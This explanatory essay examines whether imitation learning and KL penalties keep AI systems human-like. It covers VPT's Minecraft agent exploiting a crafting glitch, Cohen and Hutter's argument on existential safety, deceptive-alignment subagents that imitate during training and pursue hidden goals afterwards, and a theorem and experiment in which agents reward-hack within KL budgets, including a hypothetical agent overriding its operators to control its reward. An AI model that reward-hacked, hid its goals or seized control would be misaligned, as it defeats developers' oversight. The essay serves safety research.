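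The comparison doesn't prove that forgetting caused the stall. The penalty also served to make the agent fall back on human-like behaviour whenever it had no reason to prefer one action over another, so removing it took away a source of exploration as well as the protection against forgetting. The run without the penalty also used a learning rate about a seventh as high, the best of five that the researchers tried, because at the standard rate the agent didn't even learn to collect logs. Each result comes from a single run.

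Evidence from other games makes forgetting more plausible. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) studied the dungeon game NetHack and the platform game Montezuma's Revenge. They found that fine-tuned models got worse in situations they had handled well after pretraining but did not encounter early in fine-tuning. Standard methods for retaining knowledge largely fixed this. In one NetHack setting, the score rose above 10,000, compared with a previous best of 5,000 for neural networks.

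### Why the foundation model stalled

Even with the penalty, the agent that started from the foundation model never learned to smelt iron. Baker and colleagues thought it was too unlikely to try smelting even when it had the materials, which would be the usual exploration problem in reinforcement learning.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results co-written by one of VPT's creators, describes another problem, a glitch in the game. If the player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the menu at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without the player having made it. The item is useless, but the reward function counted it. The agent learned to collect rewards this way, and the VPT researchers suspect this was the main reason fine-tuning directly from the foundation model failed.

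The two accounts conflict on how far the agent got. According to Dharna and colleagues, it had no working crafting table and could not make a pickaxe. The 2022 paper reports that it reached iron ore, which takes a stone pickaxe to mine. The glitch may have dominated a different run or an earlier phase of training.

The scoring may explain why the early-game model did not exploit this glitch. A phantom crafting table earned 1 point, the same as a real one, but a real one led to tools and ores worth another 20 points, not counting diamonds. An agent that often makes real tables will discover these extra rewards, while one that rarely does may settle on phantom tables first. Dharna and colleagues report the researchers' guess that the early-game model was more likely to craft real tables because its videos repeatedly showed people doing so. If so, the human data prevented reward hacking by making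 the extra rewards easier to find, not by making the agent avoid exploits. A policy trained on a much broader range of human play did exploit the glitch.

### Comparison with human players

The researchers also gave contractors 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe from scratch. The comparison with the agent includes only what the contractors obtained in the first ten minutes, the length of the agent's episodes.

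| Item | VPT agent | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamonds | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent was clearly more reliable than the human contractors at making iron pickaxes and slightly more successful at finding diamonds, but the contractors made diamond pickaxes almost five times as often. Four in five of the contractors who found diamonds within the time limit also made the pickaxe, compared with about one in eight of the agent's episodes with diamonds.

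Even the result for iron pickaxes needs some qualification. The agent had practised in ten-minute episodes, while the contractors could pace themselves for twenty minutes. The policy had also cloned the play of people in web videos rather than that of the contractors, and nobody measured how often the people in the videos could make these items in ten minutes. The researchers describe the contractors, who were freelancers, as proficient, but the job advertisement did not ask for Minecraft experience.

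The VPT results show only that the agent could match or beat ordinary competent players at part of a task. The best players are far better than that. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, put the record for finishing the whole game in a random world at under seven minutes.

The agent also reached that level without playing quite as people do. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) found that the trained network had a memory of about six seconds, though its task took several minutes. They also placed a villager in brown clothes under tree leaves and held him in place with invisible blocks. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent mistook him for a tree trunk and punched him to death. Villagers who were free to move ran away, and the agent then left them alone. The test was contrived, but it shows that a policy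 can copy human actions without recognising objects as people do.

### Minecraft agents since VPT

Later agents that use a mouse and keyboard have kept the two stages but changed other parts of the training. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned to predict what the game would show next from about 2,500 hours of the VPT contractors' recordings. It then did its reinforcement learning inside those predictions, with a KL penalty toward its imitation policy, and never played the real game during training. In hour-long tests in the real game, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. Those rates are well below VPT's, but VPT's reinforcement learning used 1.3 million episodes in the real game.

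In *HiSTEVE 1.0*, Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026) started from a model already trained on images and text. On 20 short Minecraft tasks, imitation alone succeeded 50% of the time. Teaching the model facts about the game before the imitation stage raised this to 65%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 81%. Reinforcement learning did not improve success on long tasks, which stayed at 14%. The complete system, which adds a separate language model to plan and track progress, reached 25%.

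General-purpose models now get much further into the game. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played for 141 hours through an ordinary computer interface and got further than any previous AI system in that test, according to Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra supera a otras IA en Minecraft* (2026). It collected two of the rarer materials needed to reach the final boss, the Ender Dragon. It then spent several hours growing potatoes after an exploding monster destroyed its belongings.

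The following month, Faldor and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that four Gemini 4 Argon agents had killed the dragon in 27 hours, starting from a random world on Easy difficulty. The agents died 605 times. They wrote 2,783 short programs rather than using the screen or a keyboard. The programs used a software library that reported the agents' surroundings and carried out basic actions such as digging and walking. Two earlier AI systems had also killed the dragon, as Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* points out, but one played a preselected world with hostile monsters turned off and the other had 37 ready-made tools. The Gemini agents were ordinary coding agents, not built for Minecraft.

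## The argument that imitation limits ability and danger, 2020 to 2024

In StarCraft and Minecraft, agents that had only copied people played much worse than they did after reinforcement learning. Some AI safety researchers thought this weakness could be useful. If a language model trained only on human text stays near human ability and behaves roughly as people do, developers could get a lot of useful work from it, including safety research, before risking training with rewards. The plan requires both conditions to hold. Researchers disagreed about both, and much of the case that the model would behave like people depends on its ability staying near the human level.

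### The case for an ability cap

The behaviour cloning loss rewards only matching the demonstrators, so if a chess model chose a better move than theirs, training would push it back toward their move. Behaviour cloning also needs demonstrators, so it could not have produced a Go program if nobody had ever played Go.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) bases a safety strategy on this view. It treats a language model as a predictor of what text the world would produce, and a prompt as a condition on that world. For example, a user might describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the write-up dated one year later. To answer well, the model has to predict a year of the researcher's work. The result could be slightly superhuman in speed, because it arrives in minutes, but its quality would be that of good human research.

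The strategy is to keep the model predicting people and to aim no higher than "slightly superhuman" on individual tasks, because a model asked for text that no human could have written may treat it as an AI's writing and predict what that AI would write. This restriction gives up any ability that people lack.

### Predicting people and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, objected in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a person can take more skill than being that person. His example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer picked the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A model predicting the page from left to right has to factor each product to predict the primes, which is extremely hard for large numbers. Similarly, scientists report the results of an experiment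 after running it, but a model has to predict those results.

In these cases the model would also show the extra skill in its output. Given a new product, a perfect predictor would write the correct factors, which the page's writer could not have found from the product alone. The cloning loss therefore doesn't limit the model to human-level ability, though training may not take it past that level. Yudkowsky himself didn't expect a language model to factor large numbers, and such passages are a small part of human text.

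In other cases, a model's skill stays hidden. A model that perfectly imitates a weak chess player must predict that player's mistakes, so it makes them too. It may be able to tell good moves from bad ones, but a user who only sees it play would think it weak. Rewards in the second stage of training could bring out the hidden skill quickly.

A simpler objection is that imitation can pool many people's knowledge. A language model is trained on text by doctors, lawyers and programmers, and no single person knows what all of them know. The model can therefore be superhuman in breadth even if the ability cap holds for every question, so that each answer is one some person could have given.

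### A chess imitator that beat its demonstrators

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed that an imitator can also outplay all of its demonstrators at a single task. They trained three networks, each with about 50 million parameters, to predict moves in games from the chess website Lichess. The training games came only from players rated up to 1,000 for the first network, 1,300 for the second and 1,500 for the third. None of the networks received rewards or searched ahead.

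The result depended on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature τ, the model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales:

p_τ(a) = p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ p(b)^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts the demonstrators would, and near 0 it almost always plays the most likely move. At 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a rating of about 1,500. The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly exceed that rating.

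Averaging explains the improvement. Suppose that in a position 40% of players find the best move and six different mistakes are each made by 10%. A clone at temperature 1 finds the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, at 0.25 about 98%, and at 0.001 almost always. Because the players make different mistakes but find the same good move, the most popular move is better than the typical player's choice. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the gain came from a fairly small number of positions where the choice of move mattered a lot.

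They also proved, for a simplified setting, that lowering the temperature is necessary for the clone to outscore its best demonstrator. At temperature 1, the clone's expected score is the average of its demonstrators' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them.

When most players make the same mistake, lowering the temperature makes a clone repeat it more often. If 55% of players make a tempting but wrong capture and 45% find the right move, a clone at a temperature of 0.25 finds the right move only 31% of the time, and near 0 it almost never does. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1,500 network failed to improve because stronger players' choices are less varied, which leaves fewer independent mistakes to average out.

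Sampling at low temperature follows the same formula as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, if the reward for a move is the logarithm of the move's own probability. This favours popular moves, whereas a real reward favours moves that work. The chess networks therefore broke the ability cap in its strict form, but they could not go far beyond it, because no temperature will make a network regularly play a strong move that its demonstrators hardly ever play. A rating of 1,500 is only what Lichess gives every new player.

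AlphaStar's imitation policies, by comparison, ranked below most of the players they had copied. The difference probably arises because a chess position is fully visible and a game takes only a few dozen moves, so small errors have less time to add up than in StarCraft.

### Cohen and Hutter's argument for safety

A modest breach of the ability cap would matter less if the conduct limit held. The most direct defence of that limit comes from Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue as follows:

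1. An advanced system trained to imitate humans will probably imitate them well, so its behaviour will be hard to tell from theirs.
2. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
3. Very few humans who had such control would accept human extinction.
4. A system that took total control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation on two counts.
5. So an advanced imitator will very likely not do this.

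Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts otherwise should argue carefully for each step. They contrast imitation learners with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible, and they want regulators to treat the two differently. The paper circulated in early 2024 and later appeared in *AI Magazine*.

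The argument depends on good imitation, because a weak imitator may fail in ways no human would. Christiano points out in *Against mimicry* that if a system can't match its demonstrator exactly, the outcome depends on how it approximates. A clone of an expert programmer might learn to delete old code without learning which code is safe to delete.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) cover some of this gap with a formal result in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They studied an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and can hand control back to the demonstrator, which it does less and less often as it learns. They proved an upper bound on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. The guarantee doesn't apply to an ordinary language model, which has no demonstrator to hand control back to and produces an answer however unfamiliar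 the situation is.

### Unable or unwilling

Grilo (2024) shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the researcher Matthew Barnett raised an objection. Barnett wrote that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, and that the historical record contains no data on what people would do if they could. He agreed that imitators are probably safe, but because they will be weak, not because people would turn down absolute power.

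The objection makes no difference for a perfect imitator in ordinary human circumstances. If people fail to take over the world because they can't, the imitator will copy that failure too. The objection matters once the system's circumstances are no longer human. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of an imitator at 50 times human speed and lets them share what they learn. Each copy might still act as a person would, but no person has ever been in that position, so the training data can't determine what the copies would do.

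Grilo replied that most people wouldn't want that much power. Someone given $10 million would invest it safely rather than take great risks to reach $10 trillion, and a good imitator would share that attitude. There would also be many imitators, and they would limit each other. Barnett expected that more than 10% of people would take the $10 trillion without others' consent if they could get away with it. Neither had evidence, and a survey wouldn't provide much, since people may not know how they would behave.

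The two did agree that very few people would want everyone dead, which is Cohen and Hutter's third step. Unlike the second step, this one doesn't depend on the imitator being weak, so the argument gives a better reason to expect that a powerful imitator would spare humanity than that it would leave humanity in charge. A training stage that makes the system much more capable than people removes support for the second step even if the system's motives stay the same.

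Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, objected to the third step on different grounds. He argued that some people, including certain violent extremists, want mass death, and that a system that imitated them would have the same goal. Grilo answered that such groups can't afford to train the leading models, which imitate humanity in general. But a model trained on everyone's writing has also learned to predict extremists, and a user can get it to imitate them with only a prompt, at almost no cost.

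### Could an imitator hide a planner?

Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments that an imitator could become dangerous anyway. The best known is deceptive alignment, which they adapt from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper led by Evan Hubinger. In this argument, training produces a network containing a subagent, a part that plans to achieve a goal of its own. The subagent knows that it runs on a computer on Earth and that training will alter the network if its output fails to match what humans did. To protect its goal, the subagent lets the network imitate people perfectly during training, so nobody could tell the network from an honest imitator on the training data. It then pursues its goal once the system is in use.

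One of Cohen and Hutter's two main replies is that nothing in training would lead the subagent to hold those beliefs. The subagent affects the loss only through the current prediction. A subagent that regards the network's computation as its whole world, ending with the next prediction, would do just as well and would be simpler.

The other reply is that training should replace the deceptive subagent with something simpler, or put its parameters to better use. To imitate people, the network must contain a part that predicts what a human would do. During training, the subagent only has to approve that part's output every time, and Cohen and Hutter remark that a rock could do that. Since the subagent can only approve or refuse, it has no fine control over how each update changes it.

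The first reply is a little weaker now that human text includes many explanations of how developers train language models, because a model can learn from them the facts that the subagent would need. But a model can predict an article about training without using it to plan, and next-word prediction doesn't favour a model that plans with it.

The second reply is less certain. Suppose the subagent's approval acts as a valve with a setting g between 0 and 1, computed by the standard sigmoid function. The direct pressure on the valve is then proportional to g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when the valve is half open but only about 0.001 when g is 0.999. This pressure would hardly change a subagent that approves firmly enough. Other forces, such as the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly at each update, would still weaken it, but perhaps slowly. Cohen and Hutter concede that this argument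 is not conclusive and depends on the network's design.

Both replies work only if the model is trained solely to predict. When a reward arrives after hundreds of actions, a part of the network that plans ahead and tracks the effects of its actions becomes useful. That doesn't make deception likely, but Cohen and Hutter's reasons for dismissing it don't apply to a model that goes on to reinforcement learning. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty can't be relied on to make those reasons apply.

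### Imitating something dangerous

A shorter version of the safety argument appeared in forum discussions of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. According to this version, an imitator won't deliberately do what its demonstrator wouldn't do, while a system trained on rewards may find creative and harmful ways to earn them. This version includes no claims about human nature or world history. It also doesn't rule out harm that a demonstrator would be willing to do.

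The argument therefore depends on who the demonstrators are. If someone trained an agent by reinforcement learning and then trained a second model purely to imitate its recorded behaviour, the second model would be about as dangerous as the first. Hubinger and colleagues worried about a less obvious case, in which a model predicts the output of an AI system without its users realising. They argued that people should not trust even a human-level AI that is doing its best to mimic a malign superintelligence, just as they should not trust a human doing the same.

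Cohen and Hutter rebut a similar argument, based on a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen in which a model comes to see itself as the superintelligent AI that people have written about, and behaves accordingly. They reply that a human author can describe a takeover in a story but can't write a plan that would work in reality, so an imitator of that author can't either. The reply is sound for an imitator of ordinary ability, but it again assumes that imitation caps the model's ability. It would offer little reassurance about a model that had read the same stories and then learned through rewards to make plans that succeed.

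### How far imitation could go

By 2024 few people expected developers to avoid reinforcement learning, and the discussion turned to how much they would need. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, found it implausible that pretraining larger networks and applying "light RLHF" would produce a schemer, an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Turner did not extend this claim to systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents.

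"Light" had no agreed meaning. One commenter under Turner's post defined it as training that steers a model without teaching it anything qualitatively new, such as one round on fewer than 100,000 examples. The commenter doubted that this still described GPT-4 or Claude 3, the leading models of the time, which had probably had a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks like coding. If the rewards did teach a model nothing new, a second copy of the pretrained model should be competent enough to monitor it as a safeguard. Another participant disagreed, because detecting a deception can be harder than producing one.

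A third commenter was hopeful, arguing that imitation would remain the most efficient way to gain new abilities until models were very close to the human level. Models trained mostly by imitation could then automate safety research, and riskier training would matter much less if it came only after that.

The obvious counterexample was AlphaStar, which needed an enormous amount of reinforcement learning to reach a level somewhat below the best humans. StarCraft, like real projects, involves long sequences of decisions, and language models in early 2024 arguably did not match top professionals at long tasks in any field. The reply was that AlphaStar is a poor guide to language models because it played one game, had a clear reward in winning, and had far less human data to learn from. It also needed imitation to get started.

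These differences are real, but the difference in data is weaker evidence than it seems. The StarCraft imitators that Mathieu and colleagues trained on nearly three times as many recordings were no stronger than AlphaStar's own imitators, so they did not learn from the extra recordings what AlphaStar learned by playing. Language models might still do better because their data is more varied as well as larger, and because it often includes people's written reasoning, which StarCraft recordings lack.

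The person who had raised AlphaStar didn't think it settled much, and made what they called a wild guess that reinforcement learning on code had improved the models of early 2024 about as much as two to three times more computing power for pretraining would have. That is a modest gain next to what reinforcement learning added to AlphaStar. Both sides agreed that the further imitation with light reinforcement learning can go while staying competitive, the less it matters how dangerous other kinds of training are. Within months, companies began to release reasoning models trained with heavy reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which made it less clear that the light kind could stay competitive.

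### Whether less reinforcement learning is safer

A separate forum discussion was about whether developers should use as little reinforcement learning as possible to reach a given level of ability. The argument for doing so is that rewards reinforce any method that works, including deceiving the people who check the results. A simulated robot rewarded only for reaching a distant point might learn to walk there, or it might exploit a bug in the simulator to fling itself across the map. A robot trained to copy recordings of walking is much less likely to behave unexpectedly.

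Several participants thought the amount of reinforcement learning was the wrong thing to measure. Imitation can itself be written as reinforcement learning. Give a model a reward of 1 whenever its next word matches the demonstrator's word a*. Its expected reward is π(a*), and the gradient, the direction in which training changes the network, is

∇π(a*) = π(a*) · ∇log π(a*)

For each example, this update is the cloning update multiplied by π(a*). The same algorithm is close to harmless with this reward but could be dangerous with another. The danger depends less on the algorithm than on how much freedom the reward leaves the model and whether the model can exploit the process that produces the reward. Rating each step leaves the model less freedom than giving a single score for the final result.

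Reinforcement learning makes a model more useful without making the underlying network larger, so a developer who cuts back on it needs a more capable network to do the same job. If the danger comes mostly from how capable the network is, cutting back could make things worse. A developer who got the same usefulness from imitation alone would also have built a better starting point for anyone willing to add rewards afterwards.

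## Whether a KL penalty preserves human-like conduct, 2021 to 2024

During reinforcement learning, developers can use a KL penalty to keep a system close to its imitation prior. Some researchers hoped this would let the system become more skilled than people while still behaving much as they do.

A KL penalty could plausibly preserve human-like conduct because it penalizes small improvements only lightly. If a chess policy raises the probability of a good move from 20% to 90%, the KL divergence is about 1.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence is much larger if the policy favors an action that people almost never take, because it depends on the logarithm of that action's probability under the prior.

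### Stronger play that still looks human

The best early evidence comes from games. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) wanted programs that play well and choose the moves people would. Imitation alone had produced weak programs. Maia, a family of chess networks, learned from about 10 million Lichess games per rating band, but the version trained to imitate players rated 1900 to 1999 played hundreds of Elo points below them.

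The researchers added AlphaGo's search rule, again guided by an imitation network. The search approximately maximises the expected result minus a KL penalty, whose strength depends on the rule's constant c. A large c keeps the search close to the human probabilities, while a small c gives more weight to the search's estimates of who is winning. The table gives the share of human moves each version predicted correctly, with 50 simulations per move.

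| Players | Imitation alone | Search, best c | Search, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100–1199 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500–1599 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Search also made the programs much stronger. At some settings they won more than 90% of games against the imitation network and also predicted human moves better than that network did. Strong players plan ahead, and a network that only imitates their moves does this badly. Adding some planning brings it closer to them, which would explain why the gain in predicting chess moves grows with the players' rating. When the penalty for departing from human play was too weak, the program predicted human moves less well than imitation alone.

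Jacob and colleagues then tried a no-communication version of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayal. Their program searched for good moves with a KL penalty toward a human-trained policy. With a penalty weight of 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as that policy and scored 1.4 times as high. With a weight of 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% on score and 6% on prediction. Two earlier agents trained by self-play predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders. The second had started from a human-trained policy, but that was not enough to keep its play human-like.

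These results support the hope that the penalty preserves ordinary conduct, but they are weak evidence about rare misconduct. If a program did something no person would do, but only in one game out of a thousand, its prediction score would barely change. The reward in these games was also the real goal, so there was little to gain by cheating. And the researchers applied the penalty while the program was choosing a move, so the results do not show how it would work combined with reinforcement learning.

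### Close to the imitator, far from the person

In 2024, Cohen and Hutter, who had earlier argued that pure imitation is probably safe, argued with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell that a KL penalty does not preserve that safety under reinforcement learning. The title of their paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, paraphrases the constraint the penalty is meant to impose on the agent. They wrote that all leading language models at the time relied on a KL penalty toward a purely predictive model.

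Cohen and colleagues first argue that safety requires the fine-tuned policy π to stay close to the human policy μ, but the penalty only keeps it close to the imitator π₀. Training the imitator makes KL(μ ‖ π₀) small, and the penalty makes KL(π ‖ π₀) small. They prove that both can be arbitrarily small while KL(π ‖ μ) is infinite.

Suppose people never delete a colleague's files, but the imitator does so in one session out of 200. The cloning loss barely penalises this because it is computed on what people did, so KL(μ ‖ π₀) is only −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats. A fine-tuned policy identical to the imitator incurs no KL penalty, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do. If deleting files earned reward, a policy could do it in every session with a divergence from the imitator of ln 200, or about 5.3 nats.

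An action with a probability of one in a million under the prior costs more, but not prohibitively more. A policy that always takes it pays

ln(10⁶) ≈ 13.8 nats

Over a 1,000-token answer, that averages 0.014 nats per token, which would be hard to notice. Skilled play can require a larger total divergence. For a chess policy that makes the 1.1-nat improvement described above on each of 40 moves, the divergence adds up to about 46 nats, so a KL limit high enough to allow that much skill could also allow three one-in-a-million actions.

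Continuing the unlikely behaviour may then add very little to the penalty, because a language model assigns a strange pattern a higher probability once it has appeared in the text. Suppose the prior gives the action a probability of one in a million the first time, one half the second time and 0.99 after that. Taking the action 100 times adds about 15.5 nats to the penalty in total. If the prior's probability had stayed at one in a million, it would have added about 1,380.

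### The theorem about new situations

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is that even an ideal imitator leaves a gap of this kind whenever something unprecedented happens. Their imitator, ξ, is a form of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that combines the predictions of every program that could be generating the data. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs start with more weight. Each program's weight then rises or falls according to how well it has predicted the trusted people's actions.

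Let U be the agent's utility function, which scores whole histories between 0 and 1, and let h be the history so far. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. For any value v below the best achievable from h, the theorem says there is a policy π that achieves more than v and satisfies

KL(π ‖ ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d

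measured in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). Here d is a constant that does not depend on the event, the time or how long the agent will run. The printed theorem allows about twice this amount, but the steps of the proof give the tighter bound. The term with v·ξ(h) is there because the program that searches for a good policy needs that number to know when to stop.

The proof constructs the policy and shows that the imitator already gives it some probability:

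1. Write a program that searches for a policy worth more than v and then follows it.
2. For every program in the imitator's mixture, make a twin that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to the policy from step 1.
3. Each twin needs at most Δ extra bits, where Δ is the right-hand side of the bound. It therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
4. Until E happens, a program and its twin make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
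5. When E happens, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the new policy gives it.
6. The logarithm of the ratio between the two policies is then never more than Δ bits, and neither is its average, the KL divergence.

If Δ were 20 bits, the twins would hold about a millionth of the weight, and switching to the new policy would increase the KL divergence by at most 13.9 nats. Reinforcement learning could make the imitator switch every time, up from about once in a million such situations.

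Step 4 makes it hard to fix the problem with more human data. Even if the trusted people would never behave like the twins, the imitator has not seen what they do after E. More data helps only by using up simple events, and it does so very slowly. An event can be as ordinary as the clock reaching a round number, and there are always larger round numbers with short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

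An agent could also imitate people until a suitable event occurs and then use its whole KL budget at once. Cohen and colleagues imagine an agent that can earn the maximum reward permanently only by overriding its operators and taking control of the reward signal. A program that adds up rewards is short, so K(U) is small. Unless the limit on the agent's lifetime divergence is fairly tight, the penalty would permit this plan even if no human in the training data would have carried it out.

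Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance would not obviously help. Total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved between outcomes, does worse even if the imitator perfectly copies the people it imitates. Under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximise the reward become more likely.

### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in a real network, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a chat, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The chat ended at 256 tokens.

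A fixed penalty per token did not work well. It was too small to matter once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a larger penalty kept the agent from learning at all. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per chat, depending on the run. This limit is stricter than developers normally use.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher led to an empty reply from the student, which the scoring model rated as neutral, worth 0.5. Because empty messages are short, the agent could collect many of these scores before the chat ended, and it switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. The first few silences used most of the budget, and staying silent after that added little KL divergence. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing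 or make the student's silence certain, but the agent used nearly all of it on the same approach.

GPT-3.5 judged the original model's chats better than those of the teacher trained with a 10-nat KL budget in 85% of comparisons, and better than those of the teacher trained with a 20-nat budget in 89%. It judged the 10-nat teacher's chats better than the 20-nat teacher's in 82%.

Cohen and colleagues did not measure whether the original demonstrators would stay silent, but they offer a rough argument that this is unlikely. A policy can always do something within a budget of 10 nats only if the prior does it at least once in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, attempts. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was probably more than 10 nats away from people while staying within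 10 nats of the model that imitated them.

Another experiment doubled the length of the chats but kept the same total KL budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The teacher agent sent empty messages about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20. Once the agent had used the divergence needed to start sending empty messages, it kept sending them for longer. Developers who look only at the average divergence per token could miss this.

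The experiment tests only part of the theory. It shows that reinforcement learning can use a modest KL budget to move a predictive model into simple, unhelpful behaviour. It does not test whether the best strategies are generally simple, and the agent did not need an unprecedented event to change its behaviour. Its silence was harmless and arose because a crude reward gave half marks for an empty reply. Both Mixtral and the fine-tuning were too weak to test the catastrophic case.

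Later work has found the same weakness under more ordinary conditions. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to score well with an AI judge, using KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluated by a stronger judge, the policies showed similar reward hacking at every weight. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies models rewarded when their final answer matches the majority of their own attempts. Changing only the answer adds to the KL penalty at far fewer tokens than changing a whole chain of reasoning, so the penalty favours a model that keeps its reasoning much as it was and settles on one answer, whether or not it is correct.

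### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator and keeping the penalty. Their replacement builds on the 2022 work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda on imitators that can hand control back to a person. It keeps a set of models that all remain plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

ν(a | h) = min over plausible models m of m(a | h)

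Suppose three plausible models give the following probabilities.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Wait | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Delete files | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

The last column adds up to only 0.78. With the remaining probability of 0.22, the imitator asks a person what to do. It never deletes files, because one plausible model assigns zero probability to a person doing so.

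The paper sums up the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If the true human policy μ is in the plausible set, the cautious imitator ν never gives an action more probability than μ does. KL(π ‖ μ) is therefore at most KL(π ‖ ν), so limiting the fine-tuned policy π's distance from the imitator also limits its distance from the human policy, which the ordinary method does not guarantee.

The remedy needs people available to answer the agent's questions. The probability of asking falls toward zero, and the sum of its cubes over all time is finite, but that still allows many questions. If the probability fell as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and would never stop asking entirely. Counting more models as plausible makes the set more likely to contain the true human policy, but the models then disagree more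 often, so the agent asks more questions.

Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained networks might approximate the plausible set, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the networks might miss the same possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behavior may limit how far a system can surpass people, and expect the method to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible.

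### How much the theorem proves about real systems

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a language model is not an explicit mixture of programs. The case for applying the theorem to language models anyway rests partly on a suggestion by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they also favour short programs. Cohen and colleagues add that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem that arises there should worry people as real systems become more careful and open-minded. These arguments are a reason for caution, but they don't establish how much probability a particular network gives to dangerous behaviour.

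The bound also depends on the size of the constant d, which Cohen and colleagues call small because it covers only a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But even 500 bytes of code is 4,000 bits, which would make the bound about 2,800 nats. The theorem therefore does not show that a limit of 20 nats per conversation would fail. It is more worrying for an agent with a single long run, since 2,800 nats spread over 10 million tokens is less than 0.0003 nats per token. The KL divergence actually required could also be much lower than the bound, because a language model may give a reasonable probability to behaviour that takes pages of code to specify but only a sentence of English.

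The theorem also shows only that a high-scoring policy exists close to the imitator, not that training will find it. *DAPO* sampled 8,192 answers in each round of training, 16 for each of 512 problems. At that rate, behaviour with a probability of one in a million would turn up about once in 122 rounds. Behaviour with a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰ would in practice never turn up, unless training could reach it through smaller steps that each earned reward. For now, the danger is therefore mostly misconduct that the imitator already produces occasionally. An agent that can work out a high-reward strategy by reasoning would depend less on sampling one by chance.

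Finally, the argument assumes that near-maximal reward is bad. This is reasonable for an agent that could seize control of its own reward, but much less so for a model solving mathematics problems with a sound checker, where maximum reward means getting every answer right.

### Developers drop the penalty

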